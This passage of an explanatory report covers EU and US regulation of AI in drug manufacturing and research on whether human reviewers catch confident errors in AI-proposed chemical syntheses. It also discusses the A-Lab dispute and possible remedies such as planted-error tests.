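The ban on language models may change before then. EMA's workshop announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, says the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing them. EMA asked the experts invited to the workshop, held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, how well guardrails can prevent or contain hallucinations, how much human oversight companies would still need, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two would be enough. Until EMA publishes a final text, manufacturers can't assume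 either that the ban will remain or that an exception will be allowed.

### The American draft on credibility

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, did not rule out any type of model. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies whose models produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance is not binding, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the law.

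The draft defines credibility as trust, established through evidence, in a model's performance for a particular use. A company first states the question the model will help answer, then the model's exact role, then the risk. It plans how to show that the model is good enough, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

Risk has two parts. Influence is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with other evidence, and consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be. The first two rows of this table are the FDA's own examples, and the other two apply the same reasoning to paracetamol:

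| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose | High | High | High |
| It checks the fill level of every vial, and staff also measure a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |
| It alone reads the NMR spectrum and confirms that a batch is paracetamol | High | High | High |
| It reads the spectrum, and a chemist also compares the batch with an authentic sample | Low | High | Medium |

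A second source of evidence lowers the risk only if it helps answer the same question. If the chemist in the bottom row measured only molecular mass, her result would fit both isomers. The identification of the isomer in the batch would still depend on the model alone, even though the paperwork listed two tests.

The FDA acknowledges that it can be hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions and how uncertain they are. In response, it mainly asks companies to describe how they built the model, including its structure, its training data and the reasons for choosing it. For a high-risk model, the agency may request all of this and more. These descriptions don't explain any single output. A company that uses a closed general model may be unable to provide them, because the supplier doesn't disclose the information.

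The guidance still appears to be a draft. FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes it as one, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* lists it as pending. The agency's plans for 2026 include a document on AI in drug manufacturing (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA's CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies and AI*), and RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions and more* describes a later addition on checking the software of AI-based systems. The timing is uncertain, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left, although the acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority.

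In January 2026, the two agencies also agreed on ten voluntary principles for AI in drug development. EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* lists them, including a risk-based approach and a clear context of use. None of the ten headings is about explaining individual outputs.

Existing law applies whatever happens to the drafts. In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used an AI tool to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. Inspectors found gaps in how the company had validated its process. According to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts*, company representatives allegedly said they were unaware of the requirements because the AI had not flagged them. Reviewers need a separate list of what the documents must contain, because they can't notice a missing requirement by reading only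 what the tool wrote.

### What applies in a research laboratory

Most planners in this field help research chemists, and neither draft generally covers that work. Annex 22 applies to manufacturing, and the FDA's guidance excludes drug discovery. A chemist who uses a language model to plan the synthesis of a few milligrams of a new compound for a test in cells therefore doesn't have to record SHAP values or prepare a credibility plan.

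She does have to work safely. In the United States, laboratories that use hazardous chemicals generally need a written chemical hygiene plan, and British employers must assess the risks of hazardous substances. These duties apply whether a colleague, a textbook or a model suggested the procedure. They are meant to prevent injury and harmful exposure, so they cover the hazard checkpoint but do little to ensure that the product is the right isomer. Checks on the route and the product depend mostly on professional practice and the laboratory's own policy. Gangwal and Lavecchia, who reviewed the field, consider human oversight indispensable for judging mechanisms, stereochemistry and the balance of risk and benefit, but this is advice that inspectors don't enforce.

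The duties change as a compound moves towards patients. The FDA's draft can apply as early as the laboratory and animal studies before human trials, if a model produces data that a company will use to support a drug's safety. Manufacturing rules apply when a company makes material for people to take.

A factory could still use a route that a language model proposed in research. Annex 22 governs models that factories use, and on a plain reading it doesn't restrict where the idea for a process came from. Once chemists have turned the route into a fixed procedure and shown by experiment that it reliably gives pure paracetamol, the factory can run it without the model. If the factory later used the model to change the temperature or approve a batch, the current draft's ban would apply.

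## Do human reviewers catch confident errors?

Each laboratory checkpoint depends on someone noticing when a plan is wrong. The worked examples for those checkpoints used a catch rate of 80% of the errors in the plans a reviewer reads, but nobody seems to have measured this rate for chemists reading routes written by a language model. In several comparable experiments on other tasks, people caught far fewer than 80% of a system's errors.

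### Why reviewers accept wrong proposals

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves and to look less hard for evidence against it. It can lead a chemist to trust the planner and accept a route that puts paracetamol's acetyl group on the oxygen instead of the nitrogen, which psychologists call an error of commission. It can also lead her to overlook a fire risk because the planner's hazard list doesn't mention one, which is an error of omission.

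Reviewers miss confident errors partly because they lack time. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of 30 steps needs two and a half hours, and if the planner is usually right, she will find nothing wrong for most of that time. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people save effort by forming a general opinion of a system's competence instead of weighing each explanation it gives. This habit does little harm on routine steps, but it leads reviewers to miss the occasional confident error.

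People also get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for target objects. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If chemists respond the same way, they will be less likely to catch each remaining error as the planner becomes more accurate.

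Another cause is anchoring, in which a person's judgement stays close to the first answer she sees. A chemist who is asked where 4-aminophenol reacts will compare the nitrogen with the oxygen. If she first sees a drawing with the acetyl group on the oxygen, she may check only whether that reaction is possible, which it is. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw a system's recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

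### Explanations that persuade either way

An explanation should help a reviewer reject bad advice, but it may make all advice more convincing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. In earlier studies, the AI had usually been much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them follow it would have improved their results. The researchers therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person.

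On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words, reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

For the beer reviews and the logic questions, this average combines two opposite effects. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the logic questions, a researcher had written an argument for each wrong answer in the same concise style as the arguments for the right ones. A language model can similarly argue for the wrong isomer of paracetamol in much the same style as it would for the right one.

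On the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on this task were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. They could learn quickly because they found out after every question whether they had been right. A chemist may wait weeks to find out whether a step works, and she never finds out whether the routes she rejects would have worked.

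### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca and colleagues looked for ways to make people think before they accept a suggestion. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, and the researchers made it misidentify that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds, or had to click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers pooled these last three designs. The table shows how people chose the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong:

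| Condition | Followed the wrong suggestion | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Decide first, wait, or ask to see it | 48% | 27% |

The delay more than tripled the share of correct choices, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, accuracy was almost the same with the delay (57%) as without it (56%), so the delay must have led to more wrong choices on other meals.

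Participants found the delayed designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. A laboratory that chooses planning software by asking chemists which version they enjoy using could end up with the version whose errors they are least likely to catch.

### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second comparison is demanding, partly because picking the better of two measured scores after the fact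 favours a score raised by chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for each task, people alone identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. For detecting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55% for people, 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

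Their newer analysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers only generative AI and shows the same pattern. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, from 171 comparisons). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values deserve some caution.

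The two analyses seem to disagree about explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The 2026 result doesn't contradict Bansal and colleagues, because when an AI is stronger than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will raise their scores. The result is also exploratory, and other features of those experiments may account for it.

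Reviewing a very good planner's output can be worthwhile even when it lowers overall accuracy. Most of these experiments count every mistake equally, but in synthesis some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose a planner is right about 90 of 100 steps. A reviewer catches five of the ten errors but also rejects nine good steps, so her verdicts are right on 86 steps, fewer than if she had accepted everything. But if each false alarm wastes half an hour and each missed error wastes 40 hours, she saves the laboratory about 195 hours, minus the time she spends reading.

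Dividing the work may help more than having a person approve everything. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. This association is exploratory too, and few experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided tasks this way. A chemist could leave arithmetic and atom counts to software and spend her time judging whether a reagent will attack a second group in the molecule.

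### Experts and planted errors

Most participants in the Bansal and Buçinca experiments were not experts, and a trained chemist should be harder to mislead. Studies of doctors suggest that training helps but does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was right, and for 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

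Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave six written cases with advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The study was small, but it tested how trained people handle known errors in fluent text.

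As far as published studies of synthesis tools show, chemists have not been tested this way. ChemCrow's evaluators rated answers, Synthegy reported a percentage of agreement from 36 chemists, and the professors in Anthropic's blind tests gave opinions on routes that nobody had run. None of these studies gave chemists a known number of errors to find, so none could report what share they caught.

Ratings and agreement with the model can be high even if a reviewer catches no errors. Suppose a model marks 40 steps as sound, but ten contain planted errors. A reviewer who approves all 40 agrees with the model 100% of the time and finds none of the errors. If she compares two routes and prefers the better one, both may still fail.

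A detection test has to count false alarms as well as catches. A reviewer who flags eight of the ten planted errors and three of the 30 good steps is very useful. One who flags the same eight errors along with 24 good steps has the same catch rate, but she has flagged 80% of both the good and the bad steps, so her flags don't help the laboratory tell them apart.

The test also needs enough errors. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20, her catch rate is 80%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The errors should resemble the planner's real ones, because a reviewer who spots every carbon with five bonds may still miss a ketone that needed protecting.

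### Hazards that the model leaves out

A reviewer who works from a model's hazard list can miss whatever the list omits. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o answered 86.55% of the text-only questions correctly, but no model scored above 70% when it had to list the hazards in a scenario itself. A laboratory that tested a model only with multiple-choice questions would therefore overestimate its ability to identify hazards, because each question already lists the possible answers.

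The models did worse on chemistry than on biology or physics. They were best at naming the most common hazards (70% on average) and worst at foreseeing what could go wrong if someone performed the procedure incorrectly (53%). For the paracetamol synthesis, a model might list acetic anhydride as corrosive but not warn about adding it too quickly. The common hazards are the ones a chemist is most likely to know already.

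GPT-4o mini, a small model, scored highest at listing hazards (67.85%), mainly because it wrote longer lists. When Zhou and colleagues limited every model to the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o did better. A longer list is more likely to include the right hazard, but a busy reader has more to skim. The models also tended to focus on a few dramatic dangers and neglect others.

Giving the models ChemCrow's tools produced inconsistent gains, and standard document retrieval often lowered their scores. Much stronger models have since replaced those in the study, so its percentages are out of date. Today's models may well score above 70%, but a reviewer would still need to know which hazards they miss.

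Some researchers may not be looking for gaps in language models' suggestions. Zhou and colleagues report a survey of graduate students at the University of Notre Dame in which over 10% regularly used language models to design experiments. More than 30% rated their trust in the models' suggestions at 3 or higher out of 5. That level of trust could be reasonable for some tasks, so the survey alone doesn't establish overreliance.

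### The A-Lab dispute

Confident errors from the A-Lab, the robotic laboratory for inorganic powders, passed several human readers before others caught them. In November 2023, its developers published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, in which they reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted (Chemistry World, 2024). Soon afterwards, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, said publicly that the analysis had serious problems. He then re-examined it with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and other chemists.

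Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concludes that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. It examines 36 products that the A-Lab's developers had classed as full successes, and finds at least one problem with 35 of them:

| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
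| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound had already been reported | 3 |

The most common problem concerns whether two kinds of metal atom in a crystal sit in a regular pattern or are mixed at random over the same positions. The A-Lab's targets came from computer predictions that assume a regular pattern. One target contained magnesium, manganese, nickel and oxygen. Chemists had reported a compound of the same composition in 1995, with its magnesium and nickel atoms mixed. One X-ray signal should be 59% as strong as the strongest signal if the atoms follow the predicted pattern, and 33% as strong if they are mixed. The measured signal was much weaker than the predicted structure would produce, which suggests that the atoms were mixed.

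In some other products, tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays so similarly that the ordered and mixed versions give almost the same pattern, so X-rays can hardly show which version was made.

Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab, had replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he supplied more data and argued that it confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could analyze the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

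The A-Lab's developers published a formal correction in 2026 (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*). They accept that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty, and explain that they meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title no longer contains the word "novel". They also removed one compound that the software had seen in training, and they stand by the remaining 40 successes except for four that their re-examination left inconclusive.

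The critics were right about novelty, the claim that had drawn most attention. Szymanski and colleagues concede this in their correction but don't accept that most products were misidentified. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. Szymanski and colleagues now state in the paper that they count a synthesis as successful if it gives either the ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues regard a known disordered version as an old material under a new name. The critics also had to reconstruct the data from published graphs and don't claim that their own fits are definitive, whereas outside reviewers assessed the developers' new analysis.

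The A-Lab made its decisions without a general language model. Specialised models trained on published procedures proposed the recipes and furnace temperatures. Another program used calculated energies and earlier results to improve failed recipes, and neural networks interpreted the X-ray patterns. The dispute therefore isn't evidence about how often language models are wrong or how persuasive their explanations are.

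Leeman and colleagues criticise the developers for checking their results for signs of the intended material without properly ruling out known materials. A chemist makes the same mistake if she measures a mass of 151, sees that it fits paracetamol, and doesn't ask what else it fits. A language model can encourage this mistake by giving a good argument for the intended product and none for the alternatives.

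The case also shows that a specialist who asks a different question can find an error that the developers and a journal's reviewers missed. Palgrave could do this because the developers had published their X-ray patterns. A list of successes alone would have given him little to examine.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The evidence for the main remedies varies a great deal:

| Remedy | Best available evidence | Main weakness |
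|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer before seeing the proposal | Controlled experiment with the public, pooled with two other designs | Takes time, and requires a reviewer who can make the prediction |
| Show alternatives side by side | Controlled experiments with the public, no significant gain in accuracy | The right answer may not be among them |
| Have the model list its weak steps | Some overlap with professors' doubts in Anthropic's blind tests | May draw attention away from the other steps |
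| Add a second reviewer | The A-Lab dispute, a single case | The second person may defer to the first |
| Plant known errors | Direct measurement of the catch rate | Measures vigilance more than it improves it |
| Run a small trial reaction | Direct test of the chemistry | Needs a measurement that can expose the error |

A chemist can make her own prediction before seeing the planner's, at least for a few decisions in a route. Software could show her 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride, ask her to mark the atom that reacts, and only then reveal the planner's product. If she marked the nitrogen and the planner chose the oxygen, the disagreement would be hard to overlook. Doing this for every step of a 30-step route would take too long, so she should save it for steps where two sites compete or where a failure would be expensive. It won't help with a reaction she doesn't know how to predict.

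A chemist has less to do when the system shows her alternatives. Bansal and colleagues tested explaining the AI's two most likely answers instead of one. When the AI was unsure, people who saw both were less inclined to agree with it, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. They may have become suspicious without being able to work out the right answer. A chemist who sees both isomers of paracetamol knows enough to choose between them, so the method might work better for her, but this is an untested guess.

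A model's list of weak steps takes little effort to produce and can direct a short review to the steps that most need checking. It can also cause errors of omission, because a step that is not on the list looks safer than it is. The laboratory can limit this by having the reviewer list the steps she doubts before she sees the model's list. Steps that appear on only one of the two lists are then worth discussing.

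A second reviewer, like a second software check, helps most if she works independently. If she approves the same steps because she has seen the first reviewer's signature, she adds nothing. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each image, so that one can catch what the other misses. In chemistry, it would help if the second reviewer had different expertise, as Palgrave did in the A-Lab dispute, and couldn't see the first reviewer's verdict.

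A laboratory could test whether its review process works by planting errors. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to keep staff alert and measure how many they find. A laboratory could occasionally add a known bad step to a route, record whether the reviewer catches it, and reveal it before anyone orders materials. Reviewers could also learn from the feedback which errors they tend to miss. The laboratory would need to keep a reliable record of every planted error, because one left in a real experiment could hurt someone.

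A small trial reaction is the only remedy in the table that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the text. The chemist can try making a little paracetamol in an afternoon and check the product. She still needs a hazard review first, and a small-scale trial won't show whether the reaction would overheat in a factory. To test step 25 of a long route on the real starting material, she would first have to complete the 24 earlier steps. She can often learn enough from a cheap molecule with the same reactive groups, although it may lack the crowding that makes the real step fail.

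The A-Lab ran hundreds of reactions, and the dispute was over what they had produced. Before the trial, the chemist should therefore write down the result she would expect from her planned measurement for each plausible product. If two products would give the same result, she needs a different measurement.
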